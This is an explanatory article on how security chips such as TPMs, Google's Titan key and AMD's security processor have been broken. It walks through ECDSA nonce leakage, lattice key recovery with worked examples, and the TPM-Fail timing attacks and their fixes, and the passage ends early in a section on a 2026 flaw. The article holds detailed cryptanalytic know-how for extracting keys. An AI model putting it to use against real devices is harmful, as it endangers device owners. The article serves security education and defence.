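# Physical and side-channel attacks that have broken security chips

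## What does a security chip promise, and how can the promise fail?

A security chip is a small computer that holds cryptographic keys and checks, or at least records, what software a larger machine starts with. It can be a separate part on a circuit board or a section of a bigger chip. Bank cards, passports, phones, login tokens and most servers contain one. The standard version for computers is the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. More than two billion devices now have a TPM, according to Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025), a survey by the industry body that writes the TPM standard.

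Manufacturers of security chips make two promises. The first is that the chip will sign or decrypt with a key on request but never reveal the key. The second is that only approved firmware will run. Firmware is the low-level software that sets up a machine's hardware before an operating system loads. Both promises are meant to hold even against people with physical access to the hardware. Roche (2024) writes in *EUCLEAK* that a secure element, a small separate chip designed to store keys and use them without revealing them, must protect its secrets "even when falling inside the adversary hands".

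A chip in this position is a root of trust, a component that the rest of a machine's security assumes is working correctly but cannot check. The *roots of trust* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, calls it a "starting point that is implicitly trusted." Any security check written in software depends on the software beneath it, which malware may already have changed, so the chain of checks has to start somewhere malware cannot reach. NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016) gives this as the reason many roots of trust are built in hardware. Because the rest of the machine cannot detect when a root of trust misbehaves, a buyer has to rely on evidence about how the manufacturer designed and tested the part, such as a certificate under Common Criteria, the international scheme in which accredited laboratories evaluate security products.

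### One server, from power-on to attestation

In an ordinary server, a management controller on the motherboard releases the main processor from reset, a state in which it has power but executes nothing. The processor then reads its boot firmware from a flash memory chip. The firmware loads a small program called a boot loader, which loads the operating system. Anyone who can rewrite the flash chip therefore controls everything that runs afterwards.

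Savagaonkar and Porter (2017), in *Titan in depth*, describe how Google closes this gap with a chip of its own, Titan, which sits between the flash memory and the components that read from it. (The name invites confusion. Google's Titan Security Key, the login token in one of the five cases below, is a different product, and the chip that researchers broke in it came from the manufacturer NXP.)

When the power comes on, Titan first runs its boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon at manufacture. The boot ROM tests the chip's memory and then checks the digital signature on Titan's firmware. The signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the matching public key can check. If the signature is valid, Titan runs the firmware, which checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The rest of the machine stays in reset until that check succeeds,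 so Google knows what the server ran from its first instruction. The boot firmware then loads the boot loader, which verifies the operating system before starting it.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage checks the next stage's signature before running it. The boot ROM runs first, so no earlier stage checks it. The factory fixes its code in silicon, so an attacker cannot alter it, but the manufacturer cannot correct mistakes in it either.

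Secure boot settles the matter on the spot and leaves a distant party none the wiser. Measured boot adds a record. In the scheme that Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, each piece of code computes a hash of the next piece and deposits it in the TPM before running that piece. A hash is a short digest of a file; changing the file changes the digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The TPM keeps the deposits in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into the registers that hold the boot record. It can only extend them:

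PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)

Here m is the hash of the code about to run, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function. A register that begins at 0 and takes in three stages ends up holding H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If an attacker replaces the second stage, m₂ changes and so does the final value. An attacker who controls the machine completely from that stage on may still be unable to restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input that makes the hash produce it.

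A TPM records and reports measurements, but it does not halt the machine when one is unexpected. The Trusted Computing Group survey says that a mismatch prevents the boot, which overstates the TPM's role, since something else has to act on the report. The TPM can withhold a key unless its registers contain particular values, so an altered machine starts but cannot, for instance, unlock its disk.

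Attestation lets a remote party check this record. It is a signed statement by a chip about which hardware and firmware are running. The TPM signs its register values with an attestation key, and the remote party verifies the signature and compares the values with those of approved software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls the machine the attester and the checking party the verifier, and separates both from the relying party, which acts on the result. One of its examples is a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed attestation. Google uses its own chip, Titan, in a similar way. According to Google Cloud, a server stores its credential encrypted on disk, and Titan decrypts it at later boots.

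The verifier still needs a reason to believe that the signature came from a real TPM and not from a program imitating one. The endorsement key, which is specific to each chip and vouched for by the manufacturer, provides that reason. The chip creates this key at manufacture, and the private half never leaves the TPM, as Microsoft's *Glossary* specifies. The verifier trusts the attestation key because the endorsement key backs it. Google runs an equivalent scheme for Titan. Each chip receives unique key material during manufacturing, a registry records it, and an offline authority issues the identity certificates. The authority acts only when a quorum of administrators agrees.

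The two promises depend on each other. Someone who copies an attestation or endorsement key out of its chip can sign a report about a clean machine that does not exist, and the signature will pass the verifier's check. Someone who gets unapproved firmware to run on the chip can use it to read out the keys. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) ran their own code on the security processor in AMD's server CPUs, extracted endorsement keys, and could then fake attestation reports without physical access to the target machine.

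### Where the silicon sits

The separate chip is the oldest arrangement. A discrete TPM is in effect a secure element that follows the TPM standard, with its own processor and memory and a slow electrical connection to the host. Its makers deliberately keep it simple so that auditors have less to examine and attackers have less to exploit. Trusted Computing Group ranks it as the most secure type of TPM, but its connection is exposed. CHIPS Alliance (2024), the consortium behind Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design for server chips, warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can defeat a separate chip's checks by inserting a device into the line between the chip and the flash memory.

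A firmware TPM is software that offers the same commands but runs on a security processor inside the CPU or chipset. This saves the computer maker the cost of a separate chip but gives up the physical separation. Intel's version runs on the Management Engine, a small processor in the company's chipsets. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) points out that this version shares its cryptographic code with other Intel services on that processor.

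A security processor can also be the root of trust for the entire chip around it. AMD's Secure Processor is an ARM core inside the CPU with its own memory. It starts first, checks firmware, and manages the keys that encrypt the memory of customers' virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out. Even the cloud company's administrators should not be able to read that memory. An attacker has no external line to tap between this processor and the CPU, but the processor's supply voltage comes from outside the chip, and the AMD attack starts there.

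Large operators combine these forms. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes a separate Titan chip on the motherboard and Caliptra inside processor packages, partly because tampering with a slow line on a circuit board is easier than tampering inside a package. Apple's T2 is harder to classify. It was a separate chip in Macs with Intel processors, but it was far larger than a secure element and had its own operating system and a security processor inside it.

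### Ways of failing

A chip can compute everything correctly and still reveal its keys. A side channel is information that leaks through how a computation runs, such as its time, power use or electromagnetic emissions, and an observer can measure it without disturbing the computation. If a signature takes slightly less time when a secret number is small, an observer who times many signatures learns something about that number from each one, and may be able to recover the key with statistics or algebra. Measuring emissions requires a probe close to the chip, while measuring time may require only a clock and the ability to request signatures.

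Fault injection, or glitching, means disturbing a chip so that it computes wrongly at a chosen moment. Digital logic needs time to settle between ticks of its clock. When the supply voltage drops, signals travel more slowly, and the next tick may capture a value before it is correct. This can flip a bit or skip an instruction, which is serious if that instruction was the one that rejects a bad signature. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), puts the equipment for voltage or clock glitches at $50 to $600, for electromagnetic pulses at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and for lasers at $500 to more than $50,000. It reports success rates of 1.4%, about 2% and nearly 100% respectively. These figures come from shop prices and separate experiments, so they are only a rough guide. Even a 1.4% success rate can be enough, since an attacker who holds the machine can usually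 restart it and try again.

In an invasive attack, the attacker removes the chip's package, photographs the circuits under a microscope, and probes or rewires them, sometimes with a focused ion beam. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that remove the package or the chip's layers from those Caliptra is meant to resist. None of the five cases required probing or rewiring a chip's internal circuits, so they provide little evidence of how well security chips withstand a laboratory willing to do so.

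A chip can also fail by generating a weak key, which an attacker may be able to guess even if the chip never leaks it. An RSA key, a widely used type, is secure only if nobody else can work out the two large prime numbers it is built from. Chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated primes with a special structure, and the ROCA attack used that structure to compute the private key from the public one.

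The last way the promise can fail is through an ordinary programming mistake, as happened with the T2. Boot ROM can contain bugs like any other software, and some of it has to handle outside input before any protection is running.

| Case | Chip | Way of failing | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Security Key | NXP secure element in a login token | Leakage through electromagnetic emissions | About 10 hours with the token |
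| TPM-Fail | Intel firmware TPM; STMicroelectronics discrete TPM | Leakage through response times | The ability to time signatures, for the Intel TPM even over a network |
| ROCA | Infineon security chips, TPMs among them | Mathematically weak keys | A public key |
| AMD voltage glitch | Security processor inside server CPUs | Induced fault | Physical access to a CPU |
| Apple T2 | Separate chip that controls a Mac's start-up | Software bug in boot ROM | A cable to the Mac |

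Only the Titan and AMD cases are physical attacks in the strict sense that the attacker measures or disturbs the electronics. TPM-Fail needs only timing measurements, ROCA needs only the victim's public key, and the T2 attack runs in software once someone has plugged in a cable. CHIPS Alliance makes much the same distinction in its threat list, where it classes timing, cryptographic analysis and the abuse of software interfaces as logical attacks. Fault injection does not always require touching the machine, however. Liu and colleagues include RowHammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows.

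### Access, reach and repair

Three questions matter for every case: what access the attack needs, whether it exposes one chip or every chip of a model, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

An attacker's access can range from reading a public key, to sending requests over a network or running software on the machine, to spending hours alone with the hardware. Google Cloud treats physical access as a real threat even to servers in guarded buildings. Its list of threats includes staff and contractors with a legitimate reason to open machines for repair, and malicious firmware that someone installs at a compromised manufacturer or while the hardware is in transit.

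A flaw can affect many devices and still require a separate attack on each one. Roche found a leak in Infineon's cryptographic library that, as far as he knows, affects all the company's security microcontrollers, including its TPMs, but an attacker still needs a few minutes with each device to steal its key. ROCA requires no access to the device, so one person could work through a whole collection of public keys. The AMD attack requires physical access to a CPU, but not necessarily the victim's, because an endorsement key from one genuine AMD chip can be used to vouch for a machine that offers no protection.

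How a flaw can be repaired depends first on where it is. Intel fixed TPM-Fail with a firmware update in November 2019, whereas STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip, which Moghimi and colleagues tested and found resistant. A flaw in boot ROM lasts as long as the chip does. A patch also doesn't recover stolen keys, and nobody can revoke the endorsement key in AMD's original design. Google and, later, AMD tried to solve this by deriving a chip's keys partly from its firmware version, so that a patched chip has new keys and verifiers can refuse the old ones. This works against an attacker who got in through the firmware. But Buhren and Krachenfels got in below the firmware, at the boot ROM, and extracted the secret values from which AMD's chip derives those keys, so they could compute a valid key for any firmware version.

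## How can part of a signature's random number reveal the private key?

The attacks on the Titan Security Key and on TPMs end in the same calculation. In both, researchers collected signatures that a chip had made with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme, and used emissions or response times to learn a few bits of the secret random number used in each signature. This number, called the nonce, is different for every signature and separate from the private key, but a short equation connects the two, so the leaked bits can be used to recover the key.

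### The signing equation

An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a very large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Everyone who uses a particular curve starts from the same point G. Adding G to itself repeatedly produces n different points before the sequence repeats, where n is a prime number. On P-256, the curve used in both attacks, n is slightly less than 2^256. The private key d is a whole number between 1 and n − 1, and the public key is the point dG, the sum of d copies of G. Nobody knows a practical method for computing d from dG.

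To sign a message, the chip hashes it to a number h and picks a fresh nonce k, also between 1 and n − 1. It computes the point kG and keeps the first coordinate, reduced mod n, as r. Then it computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n, and k⁻¹ is the number whose product with k leaves remainder 1. The signature is the pair (r, s). Anyone with the signed message knows n, h, r and s, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. Collecting more signatures does not help by itself, because each new equation adds another unknown nonce.

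An attacker who learns k for a single signature can solve for d:

d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod n

An example with small numbers shows how little arithmetic this takes. Let n = 101 and d = 37, and say the chip signs a message with h = 44 using k = 4. On a real curve r would follow from k, but here r is just set to 20. Then h + r·d = 784, which leaves remainder 77 when divided by 101. Since 4 × 76 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1, k⁻¹ is 76, so s = 76 × 77 mod 101 = 95. Someone who knows that k was 4 can compute 4 × 95 − 44 = 336, which leaves remainder 33, and multiply 33 by r⁻¹, which is 96. This gives 3,168, which leaves remainder 37, the private key.

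A repeated nonce also reveals the private key, even if nobody has observed the nonce itself. Suppose the chip uses k = 4 again for a message with h = 60. The new signature has s = 99 and the same r as before, so anyone comparing the two signatures can see that the nonce was repeated. Subtracting one signing equation from the other removes d and gives k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) = (44 − 60)/(95 − 99) = 4, from which d can be computed as before. *Minerva* (Jančár, Sedláček and colleagues, 2020) gives two real cases of unsafe nonces: the PlayStation 3, whose software signatures all used the same nonce, and the H1 security chip in Chromebooks, whose nonces an attacker could find by trying the possibilities. A common remedy is to compute the nonce from the message and the private key instead of drawing it at random. This prevents accidental repeats, but the nonce can still leak while the chip is using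 it.

### From a known nonce to a short one

Side channels rarely reveal a whole nonce. More often the attacker learns that a particular nonce is unusually short, meaning that it begins with several zero bits. To use this, rewrite the signing equation as

k ≡ t·d + u (mod n), with t = s⁻¹r and u = s⁻¹h

The sign ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder. The attacker can compute t and u from the signature. Every guess at d produces a value of k, so the relation alone doesn't rule out any guess. But if k begins with l zero bits, only about one guess in 2^l produces a k that is short enough.

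Finding d from many such relations is the hidden number problem. In its general form, the task is to find a secret number d given a public modulus n, random multipliers t, and the leading bits of each t·d mod n. Boneh and Venkatesan posed it in 1996 for a proof about the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and other researchers later applied it to signatures.

The number of signatures an attacker needs depends on l, the number of known bits per nonce. A wrong guess at the private key d passes the test for one signature with probability 1/2^l, and for m signatures with probability 1/2^(lm). There are about 2^256 possible keys, so roughly 2^(256 − lm) wrong ones pass all m tests. This number falls below one when m exceeds 256/l, so an attacker who knows four bits of each nonce needs at least 64 signatures, or at least 32 with eight known bits.

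The count shows that the answer is unique, but nobody can test 2^256 guesses one at a time. Lattice reduction finds the answer without testing each guess.

### Finding the short solution

Return to n = 101 and add a second signature from the same key, (63, 13) on a message with h = 31. Suppose the attacker has learned that both nonces are below 8. The two relations are

k₁ ≡ 64d + 60 (mod 101)
k₂ ≡ 67d + 49 (mod 101)

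Eliminating d leaves k₁ ≡ 10k₂ + 75 (mod 101), and the task is to find two small numbers that satisfy it. Put the coefficients into a matrix:

```
101   0   0
 10   1   0
 75   0   8
```

The lattice is the set of all vectors made by adding and subtracting whole multiples of these rows. Three times the second row, plus the third, minus the first, gives (4, 3, 8), whose first two entries are k₁ and k₂. The last entry, 8, is the bound on the nonces, which makes it about as large as the other entries could be. The attacker does not know in advance which multiples to take, but does know that this vector is short, while nearly all the others are long.

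Lattice reduction replaces the rows with shorter ones that generate the same lattice. Here, subtracting ten times the second row from the first gives (1, −10, 0). Then subtracting seven times (10, 1, 0) and once (1, −10, 0) from the third row gives (4, 3, 8). This vector has length 9.4, and apart from its negative, no other nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter than 10. Its first entry is k₁ = 4, so the attacker gets d = 37 from the earlier formula and can confirm it by checking that dG equals the public key.

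De Micheli and Heninger's *Survey* (2024) of key recovery from partial information works through a larger example of the same construction, with a 64-bit n and two signatures whose nonces are 32 bits long. When each signature leaks fewer bits, the attack needs more signatures, and each one adds a row and a column. With dozens of rows, nobody can pick the multiples to subtract by eye, so attackers use standard algorithms. LLL, named after Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, repeats the two moves above, subtracting and reordering, until the rows stop improving. It is fast but may miss the shortest vector in a large lattice. Albrecht and Heninger's *On Bounded Distance Decoding with Predicate* (2021) describes a stronger algorithm, BKZ, which finds the shortest vector within a block of rows, puts it into the matrix, and moves to the next block. It then starts again at the top, and repeats until little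 changes. Larger blocks find shorter vectors but take much longer. De Micheli and Heninger put the comfortable limit at about 100 dimensions.

### How many signatures an attacker has to collect

An attacker cannot make the chip use short nonces and has to wait for them to occur. About one random nonce in 2^l begins with l zero bits, so the attacker keeps that fraction of the signatures and discards the rest. Moghimi and colleagues measured how many short-nonce signatures they needed for Intel's TPM. The table's last column multiplies that number by 2^l to estimate the total number of signatures an attacker must collect.

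| Leading zero bits | Minimum (256/l) | Short-nonce signatures used | Share of nonces this short | Signatures to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 78 | 1 in 16 | 1,248 |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 1 in 256 | about 9,000 |
| 12 | 22 | 23 | 1 in 4,096 | about 94,000 |

The four-bit row explains why Moghimi and colleagues report about 1,300 observations for the whole attack. The theoretical minimum is 64 × 16 = 1,024, but they used 78 short nonces instead of 64, which gave a 92% chance of success. Waiting for shorter nonces makes the lattice smaller and the reduction faster, but reduction took only about a minute in 70 dimensions and was not the slow part of the attack.

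By the same arithmetic, using fewer known bits should require even fewer observations. De Micheli and Heninger say that an attack using three bits per nonce needs around 95 signatures, which take about 760 observations to collect. This was not possible with Intel's TPM, which leaked zeros only in groups of four. Using fewer bits also requires a larger lattice. *Deterministic ECDSA on secp256k1* (2026) reports that lattice attacks on 256-bit curves have succeeded with two bits per nonce and 146 signatures, but that nobody has yet broken such a curve using one error-free leading bit. Attacks based on Fourier analysis can use a single bit, but they need far more signatures. One took about 2^29 signatures on a 192-bit curve, and the paper's model gives roughly 2^47 for a 256-bit curve.

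Both halves of the counting rule have exceptions. The minimum of 256/l assumes that the right vector must be the shortest in the lattice. Albrecht and Heninger got slightly below it by collecting many short vectors and testing each against the public key. An attacker who can tell exactly how short each nonce is can also use a different number of known bits from each one. Jančár and colleagues calculate that about 342 observations contain enough information for a 256-bit key if every nonce with two or more leading zeros contributes all of its known bits. Their method needed 500 observations on simulated data without noise.

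When a programming error makes every nonce short, an attacker can use every signature. *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) explains that PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote machines, produced nonces of at most 512 bits for a 521-bit curve, so the first nine bits were always zero. Under the rule, an attacker needs only 58 such signatures to recover the private key.

### Known bits in the middle

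The known bits need not be zeros, since an attacker can subtract any known leading part from the nonce. Nor do they have to come first. If the attacker knows the last l bits, dividing the relation by 2^l mod n turns it into the ordinary problem. Bits in the middle are harder to use, because unknown bits remain on both sides:

k = x + 2^a·c + 2^b·y

Here c is the known block, which occupies positions a to b − 1, and x and y are the unknown parts below and above it. Because each signature now has two short unknowns, this is called the extended hidden number problem. The same reduction algorithms apply, using a lattice with one dimension for each unknown part plus one more.

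Roche, Lomné and colleagues (2021) had to solve this version for the Titan attack, described in *A Side Journey To Titan*. They practised on a smart card with a very similar NXP chip, where they could set the key themselves. From 4,000 signatures they learned an average of 27.5 zero bits per nonce. If those bits had been consecutive, about ten signatures would have satisfied the counting rule. But they were scattered, and an isolated known bit does more harm than good because it splits one unknown piece into two, which enlarges the lattice and adds very little information. The researchers therefore kept only nonces with at least five zeros in a row, which left 180 of the 4,000. In simulations, 80 such signatures without errors gave LLL about a 50% chance of finding the key. BKZ, which they tried later, always succeeded with fewer than 60, close to the minimum of 52.

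A good part of that success rate came from a small adjustment. A nonce piece between 0 and some bound B has an average well above zero, and shifting the range to run from −B/2 to B/2 makes the target vector shorter. *A Side Journey to Titan* (Lomne and Roche, 2021), the longer report on the same attack, states that the success rate would have been 0% instead of 50% without this step.

The position of the known block also matters, though nobody has explained why. Roche and colleagues simulated the attack using 60 signatures, with a known five-bit block at each position in turn. It worked best at positions where n, written in binary, has a run of zeros or ones. On P-256, the upper half of n consists largely of such runs, and the chip leaked the upper half of the nonce most clearly.

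### When some of the bits are wrong

All of this assumes the attacker has read the bits correctly. Suppose k₂ in the small example had really been 60, but the attacker had taken it to be below 8. The vector containing the true nonces would then be long. Reduction would still return some short vector, but it would lead to a wrong key and wouldn't show which signature had been misread. Jančár and colleagues note that underestimating the number of leading zeros is harmless, because a nonce with six still has the four that the attacker assumed.

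Even a small chance of misreading each bit makes a mistake likely across many bits. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) gives the chance of at least one mistake among l bits as 1 − p^l, where p is the chance of reading one bit correctly. At p = 99%, a block of five bits contains a mistake about 5% of the time, and the chance that 80 blocks are all correct is below 2%.

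Attackers deal with this in two stages. First they discard every signature whose measurement is at all doubtful, so they must collect more at the start. Then they draw a random subset of the rest, run the reduction, check the candidate key against the public key, and draw again if it fails. If a draw succeeds with probability p, the expected number of draws is 1/p, as *Certified Side Channels* (2019) points out. On the practice card, 5 of the 180 selected nonces were wrong. A random draw of 80 avoids all five about one time in twenty, and LLL then succeeds about half the time, so the attack should take around 40 draws. Roche and colleagues needed a few tens of draws, each taking 100 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor.

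## How did response times give away keys held in TPMs?

In the TPM-Fail study, Moghimi and colleagues found the short nonces in TPM signatures using only the time each TPM took to answer signing requests. They had no source code and opened no chips. They tested eight computers, all running the same version of Linux. Five used Intel's firmware TPM, and the other three had discrete chips from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton.

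### Timing a slow chip with a fast clock

TPMs are slow, which makes them easier to time. Intel's TPM takes about 130 milliseconds to produce an ECDSA signature. In that time, a 3.6 GHz desktop processor completes about 470 million clock cycles, and software can read the cycle count before and after each request.

The standard Linux driver checks whether the TPM has finished, waits 20 milliseconds if it has not, and doubles the wait before each further check, so a difference of one millisecond in the TPM's response time can be lost. The researchers therefore wrote a kernel module, which is code that runs with the operating system's own privileges. The module made the driver check without pausing and read the processor's cycle count immediately before the request and after the answer.

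Only an administrator can load such a module. An attacker with administrator rights controls the machine but should not be able to get the keys, since a TPM has to protect them even from a fully compromised operating system.

On each machine the researchers created one ECDSA key, signed tens of thousands of messages with it, and plotted the signing times as a histogram. Intel's TPM produced four peaks, at about 470, 474, 478 and 482 million cycles, and the slowest peak was by far the largest. The STMicroelectronics chip produced an uneven spread with a tail of fast signatures.

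The researchers loaded their own keys into the TPMs, because knowing the private key let them compute the nonce behind each signature and find out what the fast signatures had in common. On Intel's TPM, the signing time fell in steps, one for every four leading zeros in the nonce. On the STMicroelectronics chip, it fell steadily with each additional zero.

### Why short nonces were faster

The slowest part of signing is computing the point kG, where k is the nonce. A simple method goes through the bits of k from left to right, doubling a running total at each bit and adding G whenever the bit is 1. For k = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the total goes from G to 3G, 6G and 13G. Leading zeros leave the total at zero, so a programmer can save time by skipping them, but then a shorter nonce takes fewer steps. The STMicroelectronics chip seems to have worked this way. Each leading zero reduced the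 signing time by about 200,000 cycles, or roughly 0.2%.

A faster method processes several bits at a time. The code first prepares a table of small multiples of G. For each group of four bits, called a window, it then doubles the total four times and adds one entry from the table. A 256-bit nonce has 64 windows. Intel's code apparently started at the first window that contained a 1, so it skipped one window for a nonce with four leading zeros and two for a nonce with eight. Fewer than four leading zeros made no difference, so this TPM leaked zeros only in groups of four. Each skipped window saved about 4 million cycles, or 1.1 milliseconds.

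Moghimi and colleagues inferred all this from timing, but the sizes of the peaks are consistent with their explanation. If the code skips four-bit windows, then of 40,000 signatures made with random nonces, about 37,500 should fall in the slowest peak, 2,340 in the next, 150 in the third and 10 in the fastest. Intel later told the researchers that its TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's cryptographic library. Earlier research had found leaks of this kind in old versions of that library.

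On Intel's TPM, ECSchnorr, another signature scheme in the TPM standard that needs a secret nonce, leaked in the same way as ECDSA. The researchers tested it with the attestation command, which signs the boot record. ECSchnorr ran about 1.4 times as fast as ECDSA, which suggests separate code. Signatures on a second curve, which the standard uses for anonymous attestation, leaked too. They took almost twice as long, which made the skipped windows even easier to see.

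### What each attacker needed

The researchers kept the signatures with short nonces and recovered the keys by lattice reduction. They repeated the attack with progressively less access to the machine.

| Attacker's position | TPM and scheme | Signatures needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Intel, ECDSA | 1,248 | Under 4 minutes |
| Administrator | Intel, ECSchnorr | 1,040 | About 3 minutes |
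| Administrator | STMicroelectronics, ECDSA | About 40,000 | 80 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel, ECDSA | 15,042 | 18 minutes as published, probably over 30 |
| Network client of a simple test server | Intel, ECDSA | 1,248 | Under 4 minutes |
| Network client of a VPN server | Intel, ECDSA | 44,032 | About 5 hours 16 minutes |

Two of the published times look too short. In their summary, Moghimi and colleagues say the attack on Intel's TPM takes less than two minutes. But collecting 1,248 signatures at 130 milliseconds each takes 2.7 minutes, and at the researchers' own collection rate of 385 a minute it takes a little over three. The same calculation gives about 33 minutes for the ordinary user's attack instead of 18, though neither correction makes the attack much harder.

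The STMicroelectronics chip required far more signatures because its timing differences were smaller. One leading zero bit changed the signing time by only about a twentieth of the gap between two of Intel's peaks, so noise could easily make a long nonce look short. About 156 of 40,000 random nonces begin with eight zero bits, but the researchers used only the 35 fastest signatures, which were the least likely to come from misidentified nonces. They also recovered the key from 24 signatures by assuming twelve leading zero bits, but had to generate 219,000 signatures to find them.

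An ordinary user cannot load a kernel module, so they have to time the whole request, including its passage through the operating system. This added about 4 milliseconds and merged the four peaks in Intel's timings into one. The researchers therefore kept only signatures from a narrow band of times, which discarded more than nine in ten of the useful ones and raised the total number they had to collect about twelvefold. Even an ordinary user's programs need the correct privileges to reach the TPM, as the Linux company Red Hat points out in its notice on the flaw, *CVE-2019-11090*.

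### A VPN server's key over the network

The TPM's slowness matters even more for a remote attacker, because a one-millisecond difference in response time is large compared with the variation in delays on a good local network. When the researchers wrote a minimal server that only signed requests with Intel's TPM, a client elsewhere on the network needed no more signatures to recover the key than an administrator on the machine itself.

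The researchers then attacked StrongSwan, open-source software for virtual private networks (VPNs), which connect distant computers over an encrypted link. A StrongSwan server can use a TPM to store the key that proves its identity. When a client connects, the two sides first agree on encryption keys. In a second exchange, the server's TPM signs data that include a random value from the client. The attacker poses as a client, times the second exchange from its start until the signature arrives, then drops the connection and starts again. An eavesdropper could not do the same, because the signatures travel encrypted.

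Here the network and the VPN software added enough noise to hide the peaks. The researchers used the histogram from the administrator's attack as a template for choosing which signatures to keep. Nonces with eight leading zeros worked better than those with four because their response times were further from the bulk. The attack needed 34 signatures with such nonces. About one nonce in 256 is that short, and the filter kept about one in five of those, so an estimated 44,032 handshakes would have been enough. Collecting that many takes a little over five hours at 139 handshakes a minute. The researchers actually collected about 198,000, which would take about a day at the same rate.

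Someone with the recovered key can impersonate the VPN server. But the researchers demonstrated the attack under favourable conditions, with attacker and server connected through a single switch, and did not try it across the internet. They expect connections inside a cloud provider's network to be stable enough for the attack, which would help an attacker who rents a machine near the target.

The researchers broke the STMicroelectronics chip only with administrator access, not remotely. Their remote attack was on Intel's firmware TPM. The paper's conclusion merges these two results when it refers to a remote attack on a TPM that was "certified as secure against side-channel leakage", since the certified chip was the one from STMicroelectronics.

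### Constant-time code

Response times did not reveal the ECDSA keys in two of the four manufacturers' TPMs. Nuvoton's took the same time to sign whatever the nonce. Infineon's signing time varied, but the researchers found no connection with the number of leading zeros or the number of ones in the nonce. Infineon's chips were later found to leak more through their electromagnetic emissions. RSA signing time on the Intel and Nuvoton TPMs depended on the key, but it revealed only a few of the key's bits, too few to recover the rest by any known method.

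Code is constant-time if its running time does not depend on secret data. To compute kG in constant time, the code has to go through all 64 windows, even when the first ones are zero. It also has to perform an addition for a zero window and discard the result, because skipping the addition would change the timing. Constant-time code runs somewhat slower and takes a good deal of care to write. The need for it was well known by 2019. Paul Kocher had shown in 1996 that timing can reveal keys, and other researchers had since extracted keys over a network from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The slowness of TPM signatures weakens a common objection to such attacks, which was that ordinary computers are too fast and networks too noisy for them to matter in practice.

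An operating system can also hide the timing differences by delaying every TPM response until a fixed time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues recommend this only as a stopgap. It requires knowing the longest time each TPM model can take, and an attacker with administrator rights can remove the delay.

### The fixes and the keys already in use

The researchers told Intel about the leak on 1 February 2019. Intel released a fix on 12 November with an advisory covering 24 vulnerabilities, *2019.2 IPU* (2019). It rated the flaw, CVE-2019-11090, as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, and confirmed that an attacker could exploit it over a network without logging in. Intel also listed Server Platform Services, its management firmware for servers, among the affected products, although the published experiments had used only desktop and laptop hardware. Owners had to get the new firmware from their computer's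 manufacturer.

STMicroelectronics learned of its leak, CVE-2019-16863, on 15 May 2019, and by 12 September the researchers had tested a corrected version. Owners did not have to replace their chips. STMicroelectronics' *Information on ST's TPM firmware update* lists corrected firmware for four models already in use, which computer manufacturers, including Lenovo, Dell and HPE, again delivered. The company considers the update unnecessary where nothing depends on ECDSA signatures from the TPM. Many PCs met that condition, since Microsoft (2019) found that no Windows system used the vulnerable algorithm at the time, though other software might.

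Neither manufacturer gave advice in these notices about keys already in use, which someone might have extracted before the update. Microsoft warned that customers might need to re-enroll in their security services after the update, which in practice means creating and registering new keys. Microsoft knew of no attacks, but this is weak reassurance because a series of timed VPN connections looks much like ordinary traffic, and a stolen key produces valid signatures.

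### Later measurements

TPM-Fail covered eight machines. In *TPMScan* (2024), Svenda, Dufka and colleagues examined 78 firmware versions from six manufacturers, using university computers, a test cluster and volunteers' machines. For 45 of these versions, they collected at least 1,000 keys and signatures for every supported combination of curve and signature scheme. They made the keys exportable, so they too could compute the nonces.

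Svenda and colleagues confirmed the leaks in Intel's and STMicroelectronics' older firmware and found new ones in Nuvoton's. One of the leaking Nuvoton versions was 1.3.2.8, which Moghimi and colleagues had also timed. Its ECDSA signatures take constant time, but key generation, ECSchnorr and the anonymous attestation scheme do not, apparently because Nuvoton wrote careful code only for ECDSA signing. Nuvoton had reported a timing leak in ECDSA in a later version, and Svenda and colleagues found it in the other schemes as well. They saw no such leak in TPMs from AMD, Infineon or Microsoft, but with about 1,000 signatures per combination, they could have missed a faint one.

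Svenda and colleagues' most serious finding required no timing. In three versions of Intel's firmware, the last 32 bits of every ECDSA and ECSchnorr nonce had the same fixed value. With 32 known bits per nonce, recovering a 256-bit key takes at least eight signatures, and they did it with nine. An attacker can use old signatures from a log, so updating the firmware does not protect a key that has already produced enough of them. Intel's later firmware no longer has the flaw, but the company never announced it. Svenda and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had fixed it quietly or removed it by accident while changing other code. An owner who read only the TPM-Fail advisory would therefore have had no reason to replace keys whose signatures nobody had timed.

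### The 2026 leak in the standard's own code

The ECDSA leaks threatened attestation keys and the keys of applications such as VPNs. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 threatens the endorsement key, which most TPMs use for decryption rather than signing. When a machine creates a new attestation key, a certificate authority encrypts a secret to the endorsement key and sends it to the machine. Only the genuine TPM should be able to decrypt the secret, and it releases the secret only if it also holds the new attestation key. If the machine returns the correct secret, the authority certifies the new key.

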